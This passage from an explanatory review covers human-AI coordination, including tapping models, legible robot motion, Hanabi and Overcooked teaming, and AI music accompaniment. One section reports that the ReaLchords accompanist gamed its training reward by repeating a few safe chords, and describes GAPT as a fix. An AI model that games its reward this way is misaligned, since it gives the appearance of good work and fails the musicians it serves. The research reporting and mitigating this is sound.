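first partner's interval = T1 − a·A

second partner's interval = T2 + b·A

Once they have settled down, the two intervals are equal, so A = (T1 − T2)/(a + b). Putting this back into either line gives

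common interval = (b·T1 + a·T2) / (a + b)

This is a weighted average of the two preferred intervals. The first partner's influence share is b/(a + b), and the second partner's is a/(a + b), so the partner who corrects less has more influence over the tempo.

Suppose a person prefers 500 ms and corrects half of each asynchrony, while an AI is set to 480 ms.

| AI's correction fraction b | Common interval (ms) | AI's influence share | How late the person is (ms) |
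|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 100% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 483 | 83% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 490 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 | 493 | 33% | 13 |

An AI that corrects only a tenth of each asynchrony adapts to the person but still determines most of the tempo. The person might experience this as playing together and not notice how little the AI is adapting.

The variance of the asynchrony depends on the sum of the two fractions, while the influence shares depend on their ratio, so you can't tell who has more influence from how well the partners keep together. If the person corrected 0.1 and the AI 0.5, the asynchrony would vary just as much as with the fractions reversed, but the tempo would be close to the person's.

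Tapping first doesn't show which partner leads either. The AI taps first in every row of the table because its preferred tempo is faster. *Preceding and trailing role-taking in dyad synchronization using finger tapping* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) found that in nearly every trial one partner tapped slightly earlier than the other. The earlier partner used more phase correction, and the later one adapted their tempo more. Phase correction alone would give the later partner more influence, but adapting one's tempo reduces one's influence.

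When two equally unsteady people share influence equally, their common beat wanders about 30% less than when one of them leads. This is because each person's timing errors shift the beat in proportion to their share of the influence. If someone accidentally taps 20 ms late, the pair's beat ends up 10 ms later with a 50% share and the full 20 ms later with a 100% share. With an AI partner that has no timing noise, the beat would be steadiest if the AI led completely. But steadiness is a poor reason to give the AI the lead if the person cares what the tempo is.

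Phase correction alone can't give the person full control of the tempo. The fractions of the asynchrony that the two partners correct must add up to less than 2, so if the person corrects 0.5, the AI must correct less than 1.5, which keeps the person's share of control below 75%. To give the person full control, the AI needs period correction, which adjusts its underlying tempo. If only the AI does this, it keeps adjusting until the asynchrony is zero, which happens only when its interval matches the person's 500 ms.

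If both partners correct their periods, the same formula applies, with the period-correction fractions in place of a and b. The phase-correction fractions then no longer affect the final tempo.

### Mutual adaptation, leading-following and leading-leading

Researchers distinguish three strategies for keeping time with a partner. In mutual adaptation, both partners substantially correct their timing. In leading-following, only the follower does. In leading-leading, both mostly keep to their own beat.

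The two-partner rule predicts a different pattern of correlations for each strategy. With mutual adaptation, each person's intervals correlate with the other's previous interval. With leading-following, only the follower's intervals correlate with the leader's previous interval. With leading-leading, neither person's intervals correlate with the other's. The influence shares have no meaning when neither partner corrects, because the pair has no common tempo.

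Leading-leading can look like coordination for a while. If two drummers' preferred intervals differ by 1 ms, they drift only 20 ms apart over 20 taps. That may be why the musicians in the polyrhythm experiment who hardly adjusted to each other stayed together for ten seconds. The person and the AI above, whose intervals differ by 20 ms, would be half a beat apart after about 12 taps.

Heggli, Cabral and colleagues modelled these strategies with two oscillators per person, one for perception and one for action. When they fitted the model to tapping data, mutual adaptation was associated with stronger links between the partners than within each person. In leading-following, the follower's own perception and action were weakly linked. In leading-leading, the links between the partners were weak in both directions.

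A simpler version, with only one oscillator per person, gives almost the same result for influence. The common frequency is a weighted average of the preferred frequencies, and the person who responds less has the larger weight. But in this version, the partners settle on a common tempo only if they respond to each other strongly enough to overcome the difference between their preferred frequencies. Otherwise, they drift apart. The phase-correction rule has no such threshold, because the lag between the partners grows until even a small correction is enough to hold them together. The two models therefore predict different outcomes when a person plays with an AI that barely responds and prefers a very different tempo.

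The evidence is also mixed on whether mutual adaptation requires people to merge self and other. In their polyrhythm study, Heggli and colleagues describe mutual adaptation as the most efficient strategy and link it to such merging, in which people treat their partner's taps as connected to their own actions. Leading-following requires them to keep their partner's sounds separate from their own. In the brightness task, however, people synchronised better when the two sounds had different pitches and were easier to tell apart, even without assigned roles. Merging may help with short taps at a steady tempo but not when two continuous sounds overlap and each person has to hear what they are changing.

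## How do partners make themselves predictable, and can an AI do the same?

People can't be perfectly regular, but they often make themselves easier to predict when they have to coordinate. Acting more consistently helps when their partner knows what they will do but not exactly when, while exaggerating a movement helps when their partner doesn't know what they are aiming for. An AI partner can do both, but it needs to know more about the person to exaggerate usefully than to act consistently.

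### Acting more consistently

In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), Vesper and colleagues had pairs of people press keys in response to signals, at the same moment in two experiments and in close succession in a third. People's response times varied less than when they did the task alone, and the steadier they were, the better they coordinated. This link disappeared when two people did separate tasks side by side and had no need to coordinate.

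Steadier timing helps partners synchronize their actions. Suppose Ann's and Ben's response times each have a standard deviation of 60 ms, and neither can react to the other in time. The gap between their key presses then has a standard deviation of √(60² + 60²), or about 85 ms. If both reduce their own standard deviation to 40 ms, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 57 ms. If a perfectly regular AI took Ann's place instead, it would fall only to 60 ms, because Ben's standard deviation would still be 60 ms.

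People seem to have become steadier by speeding up, since fast responses tend to vary less. In *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013) tested whether people do this mainly when they can't see each other. Twelve pairs used computer mice to fly "spaceships" to a planet, sometimes around an asteroid belt, and tried to arrive at the same time. In one condition, a cardboard screen hid each person's partner and the partner's half of the display.

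With the screen in place, people moved faster and less variably than when they could see each other. Their arrivals were equally well synchronised in both conditions, although Vesper and colleagues had expected better synchrony when partners could see each other. Behind the screen, people who varied less were better synchronised, even after the researchers controlled for speed. There was no such link when partners could see each other.

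The researchers then shuffled the data, matching each person's attempts with different attempts by the same partner. This increased the asynchronies more when partners could see each other, which suggests they had been adjusting to each other during each attempt. People behind the screen relied more on being generally consistent, which doesn't require knowing what the partner is doing at that moment. An AI with no camera and no partner model could use the same method.

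In the 2013 experiment, people behind the screen might have looked steadier without trying to be, because watching a partner's cursor may make people slower and more variable. The 2011 comparison with people working alone is better evidence that people were trying to be steady. Vesper and colleagues also split each pair's attempts in half so they could analyse the 24 people as separate cases, which probably makes the 2013 results look more certain than they are.

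Leaders also become steadier. Novembre, Mitsopoulos and Keller (2019), in *Empathic perspective taking promotes interpersonal coordination through music*, gave people without musical training "music boxes" that played a melody at whatever speed they turned the handle. Partners sat in separate rooms and tried to keep two parts of *Somewhere over the Rainbow* in time with each other. Across the 26 pairs analysed, unsteadiness (the standard deviation of the turning intervals divided by their average) was 0.283 for leaders, 0.329 for followers and 0.304 when neither partner had a role.

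Novembre and colleagues conclude that leaders steadied their tempo to help their followers. But a leader who stops correcting for the partner's errors also becomes steadier, because every correction changes the length of an interval, and a follower who takes over the correcting becomes less steady for the same reason. The three figures would then fall in the same order even if no leader was trying to be predictable.

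The steadier leaders didn't clearly help, either. Pairs kept time about equally well with and without a leader. Timing differed more between pairs who had scored high and low on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's point of view. The high scorers were 397 ms apart on average and the low scorers 630 ms, both huge gaps by the standards of trained musicians. High-scoring followers also lagged about 16 degrees of a turn behind their leaders, compared with 57 for low-scoring followers.

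Novembre and colleagues argue that the high-scoring followers were better at using the leader's regularity to predict what came next. That is plausible, but they paired people with similar scores. High-scoring followers therefore also had high-scoring leaders, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the follower. If their explanation is right, a predictable AI would help some people more than others.

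Steadiness can be a disadvantage for partners who are still learning. Sabu, Curioni and colleagues note in *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* (2020) that people whose movements naturally vary more learn motor tasks faster, presumably because they try out more possibilities. A pair that settles into a steady routine too early might never find a better one.

### Choosing actions with predictable results

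Some actions are easier to predict than others, however carefully someone performs them. *Predictive Strategies for the Control of Complex Motor Skills* (Russo, Maselli and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people moved a simulated cup with a ball rolling inside it, a simplified version of carrying coffee. The experimenters measured predictability as mutual information, which here means how much the force between the hand and the cup reveals about the motion of the cup and ball. With practice, people chose more predictable movements, even when these took more physical effort.

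In a later experiment, people could choose where the ball started. Simulations showed that starting angles between about 10 and 70 degrees led to chaotic forces, while an angle of about −30 degrees led to a force that repeated regularly. People settled on the angles that gave regular forces. Similarly, when trying to hit a target with a whip, people laid it out fully behind them before the throw, which made it move more simply.

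These people were working alone, and Russo and colleagues connect their behaviour to joint action by analogy. The analogy fits the table tennis players, who seemed to coordinate best when they hit shots with predictable results. It also suggests that a robot carrying a tray with someone shouldn't always take the path that uses the least energy, because a path that uses slightly more might keep the load from swinging unpredictably.

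People also move less efficiently for a partner's sake. In experiments reported in *Co-representation and Communication in Joint Action* (Schmitz, 2017), two people had to coordinate their movements in time while an obstacle blocked only one person's path. The other person moved as if their own path were blocked too. This detour made the two movements more alike and so probably easier to finish together.

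### Showing a partner what comes next

Consistency doesn't help much when the partner doesn't know the goal. In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action* (Vesper and Richardson, 2014), pairs tapped on a series of targets together, but only the leader knew where the targets were. In the first experiment, leaders raised their hands higher between taps, and the height depended on how far away the next target was. This made the correct target easier to distinguish from the alternatives.

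Leaders tapped higher when followers could fully see their movements, but not when something partly hid them. If the higher taps had just been a side effect of leading, they should have appeared in both cases. Pairs also coordinated better and more steadily with a full view, but that could be because the followers saw more. The second experiment therefore tested the signal separately, by showing the leaders' movements to people who had not been their partners. The changes in height helped these people predict the target.

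Psychologists call this sensorimotor communication, because a person uses the same movement to act and to inform a partner. People also use it to make up for missing information. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, a review of the subject, describes an experiment in which Goebl and Palmer limited what pianists could hear while they played duets. The pianists raised their fingers higher, which gave their partners more to see. The signals seem to have only partly compensated, though, because the pianists' timing still got worse as they heard less.

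People can also invent signals for things a movement doesn't normally show. In a study by Schmitz, one partner knew a hidden property of an object that the other needed to know. Depending on the situation, the informed partner communicated it through new ways of moving or through symbols.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, turned these ideas into mathematics for robots. They distinguish two properties that people often treat as the same:

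- Motion is predictable if it is what an observer expects when they already know the goal.
- Motion is legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

Both definitions assume that observers expect efficient movement. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and an observer who knows the goal thinks a path less likely the more it costs:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of path)

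So the cheapest path is the most predictable. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the other direction, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

In effect, the observer estimates how wasteful the movement would be if the robot were heading for each possible goal. The legibility score is the average probability the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on earlier moments. A robot therefore scores well if the observer becomes confident in the true goal early.

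Suppose a robot's hand is 40 cm from a row of two cups, one 10 cm left of centre and the other 10 cm right. The robot is going to reach for the right-hand cup, but a person watching initially thinks either cup is equally likely. For simplicity, suppose also that the person considers a path to a given cup half as likely for each extra centimetre of length.

The straight path to the right cup is 41.2 cm long. After the hand has moved 10 cm along it, the left cup is still a reasonable guess, because turning to that cup now would make the whole movement only about 1.5 cm longer than going straight there from the start. The person therefore gives the right cup a probability of 74%, about 2.9 times that of the left cup.

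The robot could instead swing its hand out to the right before turning towards the cup. The table compares the straight path with two such swings, in which the hand first moves to a point 10 cm ahead and either 8 or 20 cm to the right of centre.

| Path to the right cup | Total length (cm) | How likely the path seems to someone who knows the goal, compared with the straight path | Probability given to the right cup after 10 cm of movement |
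|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 | 1 | 74% |
| Small swing (8 cm) | 42.9 | About 1/3 | 93% |
| Wide swing (20 cm) | 54.0 | About 1/7,000 | 96% |

The straight path is the most predictable and the least legible. The small swing adds 4% to the distance and makes the goal much clearer. The wide swing adds 31% but makes the goal barely clearer than the small swing does.

The formula probably overrates the wide swing because it allows only two possible goals. A person who saw the robot's hand go that far to the right might think it was reaching for something else, or that it was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a robot's path could depart from what an observer would expect. They tested the motions on people who were new to the robot. Within the limit, exaggeration made the goal easier to recognize, but beyond it, people became confused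 and less confident about what the robot was doing.

The better kind of motion depends on what the person knows. If Ben has asked the robot for the right cup, he doesn't need a signal, and the straight path lets him predict where the hand will be. If he is about to take one of the cups himself, an exaggerated reach is better because it shows him early which one the robot will take. A robot that exaggerated every reach would waste time whenever the person already knew the goal.

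Legible motion also requires a more detailed model of the partner than steady timing does. The robot has to model the person's beliefs about it: which goals they are considering and what they would count as an efficient movement. It can easily get these wrong. If Ben has also noticed a jug to the right of both cups, a swing meant to rule out the left cup may make him think the robot is going for the jug. A curved path may also be easiest for an arm with unusual joints when a person would expect a straight one.

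*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people worked with a robot on a physical task, and that people found the robot easier to trust. Other roboticists have found that simple, straight motion can express intent as well as curved motion, depending partly on how human the robot looks. Exaggerated curves are therefore worth testing on a particular robot, but they may not always help.

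### The same AI at two speeds

An AI can also be hard to work with because it acts at the wrong speed. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, using an AI they had trained through self-play. In their first study, 91 people each played with a version that chose an action on every frame of the game. In the second, 85 people played with the same AI slowed to human speed, with gaps between actions sampled from games between people. Sixty-two pairs of people provided a comparison for both studies.

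At machine speed, teams of a person and an AI delivered far fewer soups than pairs of people or pairs of AIs. At human speed, the mixed teams still delivered fewer than pairs of people (p = 0.04) and pairs of AIs (p = 0.03), but the gap was much smaller.

The researchers divided the number of soups the mixed teams delivered by the number delivered by pairs of people or pairs of AIs, whichever did better. The result was 0.13 at machine speed and 0.75 at human speed. The pairs of AIs slowed down too, so the second score is relative to a much lower standard, and the increase doesn't mean that slowing the AI down made the mixed teams almost six times as productive. At human speed, pairs of AIs and pairs of people did about equally well, so a person with the slowed AI delivered about three quarters as many soups as two people did.

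Speed also changed how the partners divided the work. At machine speed, people did more of every task the researchers counted than the AI did. At human speed, the AI concentrated more on putting onions in the pots, while people did more of the plating. A measure of how well the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39, a fairly large difference relative to how much teams varied (d = 0.73).

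People may have left the onions to the slower AI because they could predict it better, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict what it would do. The results fit at least as well with the fast AI playing badly because it had only practised with partners that acted as often as it did. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge that its training didn't include a partner as slow, relative to it, as a person is when the AI runs at machine speed. The fast AI also did less of the work than the person despite having many more chances to act, which suggests that it was playing badly rather than acting too fast for the person to keep up.

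The comparison with pairs of people also has a weakness. The researchers recruited 226 people for those pairs but kept only 124, excluding people who had missing data or hadn't done the tasks. They kept a much larger share of the people who played with the AI. If the remaining pairs were unusually diligent, the mixed teams would look worse by comparison.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train an AI with partners of many different speeds, as Roessling and colleagues suggest, and then vary its speed when it plays with people. They could also pause the game now and then and ask people what the AI will do next. If people's answers were more accurate when the AI slowed down, that would be direct evidence that it had become easier to predict.

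### Partners whose conventions people know

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the main difficulty is working out what a partner means. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. A hint can convey much more than its literal content, but only if both players understand it the same way. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that when learning agents from separate training runs played together, they scored barely more than zero out of a possible 25 points.

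Programmers write the strategies of rule-based agents by hand, so these agents can use conventions that people already know. At Hanabi, the best average score for such an agent playing with people was 15, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), compared with 17 for pairs of people on a popular website. That agent had an explicit model of the human player. The 17 may not be a fair target, because *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people online often abandon games once they can no longer get a perfect score, which biases the data.

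Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of partner directly in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Twenty-nine people played with a rule-based agent, SmartBot, and a learned agent, Other-Play, whose training method discourages arbitrary conventions. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about the agents as teammates.

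Predictability is a likely reason people preferred SmartBot, because *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes it as using common human conventions. But people can like a partner they can't predict, and the two agents differed in many other ways. The experiment is also five years old, so it is weak evidence of how people would rate today's learned agents. It does show that a team's score can fail to reflect something that matters a lot to the person.

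Developers have also tried to make learned agents easier to understand. One of the agents in the 2025 study plays almost entirely from the information in the game, not from how other agents behave. Its hints should mean little more than what they literally state, so a stranger doesn't have to learn a private set of signals. Another option is to train an agent with partners that play like people. A learned agent in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) practised with a rule-based agent that researchers had derived from games between people.

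### Forecasting a language model

People have even less basis for predicting a language model, because it can do so many different things. They usually see it succeed or fail at a few tasks and guess how it will do at others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted the more capable models with questions those models got wrong.

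The way a model explains its answers can also mislead people. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

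This is a little like legible motion, since the model's wording gives the person early evidence about the outcome. Both studies tested models that are now old and asked people about the accuracy of answers rather than a partner's next action. Someone who can tell when a model will get a question right may still be unable to predict which file it will edit next.

### When an update breaks the forecast

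Even a good prediction of what an AI will do can become wrong when the AI is updated. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people making decisions with advice from an AI. They showed that an update can make the team perform worse even when it makes the AI more accurate.

In an invented example, an AI advises on 100 cases and gets 80 right. It gets all 20 cases of one recognisable type wrong, so Ann has learned to decide those herself, and she gets 18 of them right. Together they get 98 right. An update then fixes all 20 mistakes but introduces 10 new ones among the other cases, so the AI now gets 90 right. But Ann still decides the same 20 cases herself and trusts the AI on the rest, so together they get only 88 right.

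Ann's forecast was accurate until the update. She could learn the new pattern, but only if she notices the change and the new mistakes are as easy to recognise as the old ones.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility with what users have learned as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In Ann's example, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks, and they proposed a training method that penalises new mistakes more heavily than old ones. Developers who use it may have to accept lower accuracy. That could still be worthwhile for a partner someone works with every day, but less so for a system whose users have hardly begun to learn how it behaves.

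## What do AI music and dance partners have to anticipate?

Timing matters more for an AI accompanist than for a chatbot, because a chord that arrives half a second late may land on the wrong part of the tune. A computer needs time to process sound and produce a response, so the accompanist has to choose each note before it has received the playing that the note will accompany. The longer this delay, the further ahead it must predict. How hard that is depends on the music and the person.

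### How delay turns into prediction

If a system has a delay of d milliseconds, whatever it plays now depends on what the person was doing d milliseconds ago. To fit what the person is doing now, it has to forecast the d milliseconds in between. In beats, this is

beats to forecast = delay in seconds × beats per minute / 60

| Delay | Slow (80 beats a minute) | Medium (120) | Fast (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
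| 50 ms | 0.07 beats | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 200 ms | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 second | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 2.7 | 4 | 6 |

At 120 beats a minute, a 2-second delay covers four beats, which is a full bar in most pop songs.

The program has to predict both when the next notes will come and what they will be. Predicting the timing is easy at a steady tempo, but if the player starts to slow down after the program has set its tempo, the program will be further off with every beat. Extrapolating from recent tempo changes, as ADAM does, helps only if the slowdown began before the program had to set its tempo.

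An accompanist that plays chords doesn't always need to predict the exact next note of the melody. A C major chord fits C, E or G, so the accompanist can predict the wrong one of these notes and still play a chord that fits.

### From hearing to playing

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, built models that add one instrument to an incoming stream of music. Their models work in four steps:

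1. A codec, which is a program that compresses sound, turns the incoming audio into 50 sets of codes a second.
2. The model takes these codes together with the codes for what it has already played.
3. It predicts the next stretch of its own part, one set of codes at a time.
4. The codec turns the predicted codes back into sound.

Two settings determine what the model has to anticipate. The first, which Wu and colleagues call future visibility, is the gap between the latest input the model can use and the moment its output will play. In a live system, this value must be negative by enough to cover the system's delay plus a margin for variation. The second setting is the length of the chunk the model produces at a time. The model will fall behind if a chunk takes longer to generate than to play.

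Longer chunks make the system more stable but less responsive. If a model works 200 ms ahead in one-second chunks, the end of each chunk depends on playing that is 1.2 seconds old, or 2.4 beats at 120 beats a minute.

An AI partner can reduce this problem by repeatedly replacing its old predictions with new ones. In *Real-Time Language Model Jamming*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides music into sixteenth notes, each lasting 125 ms at 120 beats a minute. In their example, the musician's computer sends a request to a server every two sixteenths. Each reply covers five sixteenths but takes one and a half sixteenths to arrive.

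A request sent at step 2 covers steps 2 to 6, but steps 2 and 3 have already begun when the reply arrives, so the system can use only the predictions for steps 4 to 6. The next request, sent at step 4, covers steps 4 to 8, and its reply arrives in time to replace the old prediction for step 6. If the reply to the third request is late, the system plays its existing predictions through step 8 and has nothing to play at step 9. Predicting further ahead would fill that gap, but the predictions would take longer to generate and would depend on older information about the player.

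### What finished recordings leave out

Wu and colleagues trained their models on Slakh2100, a collection of 145 hours of music that software had produced from digital scores. For each example, they took a ten-second passage, removed one instrument and trained the model to predict the missing part from some of the others.

In training, the model always predicts from the correct version of what it has played so far, but in a performance it has to continue from its own output, which may contain mistakes. One badly timed note becomes part of the input for the next prediction, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between training and performance exposure bias.

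Finished music also contains few mistakes, so the model gets little practice at recovering from them. It doesn't learn how a partner reacts either, because a recorded pianist can't respond when the model comes in early during training. A person playing with the trained model might speed up to join it or hold back to correct it.

### Playing ahead, on time and behind

To measure how much having to predict worsens an accompaniment, Wu and colleagues trained models with different values of future visibility and tested them on 1,024 passages. They scored how well each accompaniment fitted the other instruments, using a program trained to recognise parts that belong together. The last column below rescales these scores so that a part from a randomly chosen passage gets 0% and the real missing part gets 100%.

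| Latest input the model could use | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second before the moment it was playing | 50.3 | 17% |
| 0.1 seconds before | 50.8 | 21% |
| Up to that moment | 52.3 | 32% |
| 0.1 seconds after | 55.0 | 53% |
| 1 second after | 55.6 | 57% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first tenth of a second of future input. This is probably because that is long enough to reveal which notes have just started, so the model can match them instead of predicting them. A live system can't have this information, because it has to play its accompaniment before that input arrives.

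Models that had to predict at least 0.2 seconds ahead made little use of their partner's input. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with input from an unrelated passage, these models scored about the same. They were mostly continuing their own part, so a musician playing with one would have to do almost all the adapting.

A listening test with 24 people gave a similar result. They liked the model that worked one second ahead significantly less than the one that worked on time. They also chose it less often than a randomly paired part, but that difference was not significant. The test used models from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the input always included all the other instruments. Those models had generally done better on the automatic score (54% instead of 32% for the on-time model), presumably because more instruments give more clues about the missing part.

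### Better training or a shared beat

*LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the poor results came from models learning the wrong thing, rather than from live music being too unpredictable. Its model never receives its own past output as input, so a mistake can't feed into the next prediction in that way. During training, a second network compares whole accompaniments with real ones, and the model learns to produce accompaniments that this network can't distinguish from real ones. A small timing error therefore matters less if the passage as a whole still fits.

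LiveBand's accompaniment fitted the music almost as well when the model worked one second ahead as when it worked on time. Its score for matching the beat fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, which was also the score of the real parts. The earlier type of model scored 0.30 on time and 0.19 one second ahead. (Pasini and colleagues don't take LiveBand's higher scores to mean that it plays better than the real parts, since the measure rewards tight synchrony.)

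In a listening test with LiveBand working about 0.1 seconds ahead, nineteen listeners rated how well it fitted the music at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the earlier model and 4.1 for the real parts. The system is fast enough to use live, taking 44 ms on average to produce each 93 ms of sound on a consumer graphics card.

The input in these tests was still a recording that didn't respond to the accompaniment. Slakh2100 also consists largely of music with a regular beat, in which one second is often much like the one before. LiveBand shows that a model can anticipate such music, but a person who changes key on impulse or slows down to wait for the model is harder to anticipate.

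Another way to reduce the need for prediction is to give the model the beat. Bretz, Soydaner and Plaat (2026), in *Silent Metronome*, added a signal marking the exact position in the beat and the bar. The signal and some extra training tasks together raised the beat-matching score from 0.13 to 0.43. A model without the signal scored only 0.27 even with a second of future input, while the real parts scored 0.57.

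Giving the model the tempo and time signature without its position in the beat barely helped, and the score stayed at 0.14. A drummer who knows a song runs at 120 beats a minute can still play every beat halfway between everyone else's.

A shared beat, like the shared tempo plans in the ADAM simulations, leaves partners with less to predict because they already agree on the timing. Many musicians already play to a click track on stage or in the studio. But the signal in this experiment always matched the music perfectly, and Bretz and colleagues have not tested what happens when a live player drifts away from it. If the model keeps following the click, the person has to return to the click's tempo.

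### ReaLchords and its successors

Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives scores for what it tries, gives an accompaniment model practice at dealing with its own mistakes. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) used it in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* to train a model that plays chords under a melody. The model has to choose each chord without knowing the melody note that will sound with it.

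The model was first trained on about 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords from popular songs. It then played its own chords to full melodies, and other networks scored how well the chords and melody fit together. A teacher model that could see the whole melody, including upcoming notes, also assessed each chord. If the teacher gave a chord a low probability given the upcoming notes, the model being trained, called the student, learned to play it less often in that situation. The student couldn't see those notes when it chose a chord, so it had to learn which chords would probably suit them.

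Wu and colleagues measured how often the melody note belonged to the chord playing at the same time. This happened 37% of the time with ordinary training, 48% with ReaLchords and 54% with a version that also scored short fragments of the music. In the original songs, it happened 71% of the time.

The more revealing test shifted the melody by six semitones halfway through, so that almost any chord chosen for the old key would be wrong. The model with ordinary training never recovered, while ReaLchords soon adapted to the new key. ReaLchords had also learned to stay silent for the first few beats. Musicians often do the same with an unfamiliar partner, although the model probably did it because its training penalized a bad chord more than a short silence.

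Ten musicians compared eight-second clips and preferred ReaLchords to the model with ordinary training, but they didn't play with either one. In *ReaLJam*, Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned ReaLchords into a system that people could play with. It predicts the person's melody and its own chords for the next four beats. The coming chords fall down a screen towards a picture of a keyboard, so the person can see what the AI is about to play. The system can revise a chord until a set number of beats before playing it.

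Both partners can therefore predict each other. Fixing chords early makes the AI easier for the person to predict, but it means the AI can use less of what the person has just played. Six experienced musicians disagreed about when the AI should choose the chords. One liked having them chosen at the last moment, while another felt that the AI was stepping on their toes. Most said the music was more interesting when they couldn't see the upcoming chords, but five of the six chose to see them in their final performance.

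On a five-point scale, the musicians rated their enjoyment at 4.3 but the AI's adaptation and their own control at only 2.7 each. They also noticed that the AI didn't anticipate larger patterns, such as a melody coming to rest in its eighth bar. A person who knows the style would expect that ending long before hearing the notes that lead to it.

The musicians clearly preferred the versions with reinforcement learning to the one without, but the version without it also never fixed its chords in advance. That difference probably wasn't the main reason for their preference, since they slightly preferred a reinforcement-learning model when it decided its chords late.

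### When an accompanist plays it safe

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to get good scores with dull music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReaLchords tended to repeat a few simple chords that fitted many melodies. One musician complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". By playing chords that suit almost any melody, a model can avoid predicting what its partner will do.

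In a method called GAPT, the researchers added a network that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones, and they rewarded the model for sequences that looked real. Twelve experienced musicians played with GAPT, ReaLchords and the model with ordinary training. They gave GAPT the highest average ratings on all three questions, and rated it significantly higher than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control.

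GAPT also had more varied training data than the version of ReaLchords in this test, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference. A version of GAPT without that reward played less varied chords in simulations, but the musicians didn't try it.

The harmony results depend heavily on who the partner is. The table shows how often the melody note belonged to the chord.

| Training | Fixed melodies | A simulated partner that adapts | Twelve musicians |
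|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 37% | 65% | 45% |
| ReaLchords | 48% | 63% | 46% |
| GAPT | 50% | 65% | 47% |

The model with ordinary training is clearly the worst when melodies are fixed, but it does as well as the others when a simulated partner changes its melody to suit the chords. The musicians may have compensated in the same way, which would help explain why the three models are so close in the last column. As in the two-partner tapping rule, a result that depends on both partners' corrections doesn't show which partner made them. The musicians still noticed a difference that barely showed in the harmony score.

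Even the best of these models reacts slowly to a surprise. The sessions ran at 80 beats a minute and the system fixed its chords four beats ahead, so a player who suddenly changed key would hear about 3 seconds of chords chosen before the change. If the AI seems to adapt faster than that, either it predicted the change or its earlier chords happen to fit.

### Magenta RealTime 2

Google's music research group Magenta (2026) released the open system Magenta RealTime 2 in June 2026. It produces continuous music in 40 ms steps on a recent MacBook. The musician can control it with text, an audio sample whose style it should follow, or notes from a keyboard. For example, if someone holds down a chord, the system can generate a whole ensemble in that harmony.

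A change in the controls takes about 200 ms to affect the sound, compared with about 3 seconds in the first version. At 120 beats a minute, that is 0.4 beats instead of six. The shorter delay makes the system much more like an instrument, but 200 ms is still several times as long as the gap between notes that trained ensemble players try to play at the same time.

Magenta RealTime 2 responds to controls and, as Magenta describes it, makes no separate forecast of what the player will do next. To start a new chord exactly on the beat, the player has to press the keys about 200 ms early. Players can learn to do this because the delay is short and fairly constant, but they then do the predicting that an accompanist would otherwise do.

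The system also can't yet jam with a singer or violinist by listening continuously. Magenta lists streaming audio input as future work. *Live Music Models* (2025) describes an experimental way to feed live audio into the first version. But that version generated sound in two-second blocks, so at 120 beats a minute, the player would have been at least four beats further on by the time it could respond.

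### Moving with an equation

A moving hand gives a partner information continuously, unlike a tap or a note, and researchers have built computer players for the mirror game that use this information. Chao Zhai, Mario di Bernardo and colleagues designed one that balances following the person's hand with keeping its own movement style. A computer player that only copied the person would track well but would never introduce a movement of its own. Related experiments found that people coordinated better with partners whose movement dynamics were similar to their own.

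The human dynamic clamp uses a similar idea to study coordination. A person moves a hand or finger back and forth while watching a virtual hand on a screen. A computer measures the person's movement and uses it to solve the virtual hand's equation of motion in real time. Scott Kelso and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 as "virtual partner interaction" and said it was inspired by a technique that connects a living nerve cell to a simulated current.

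If x is the position of the virtual hand, y is the position of the person's, and each prime mark means a rate of change, the equation is

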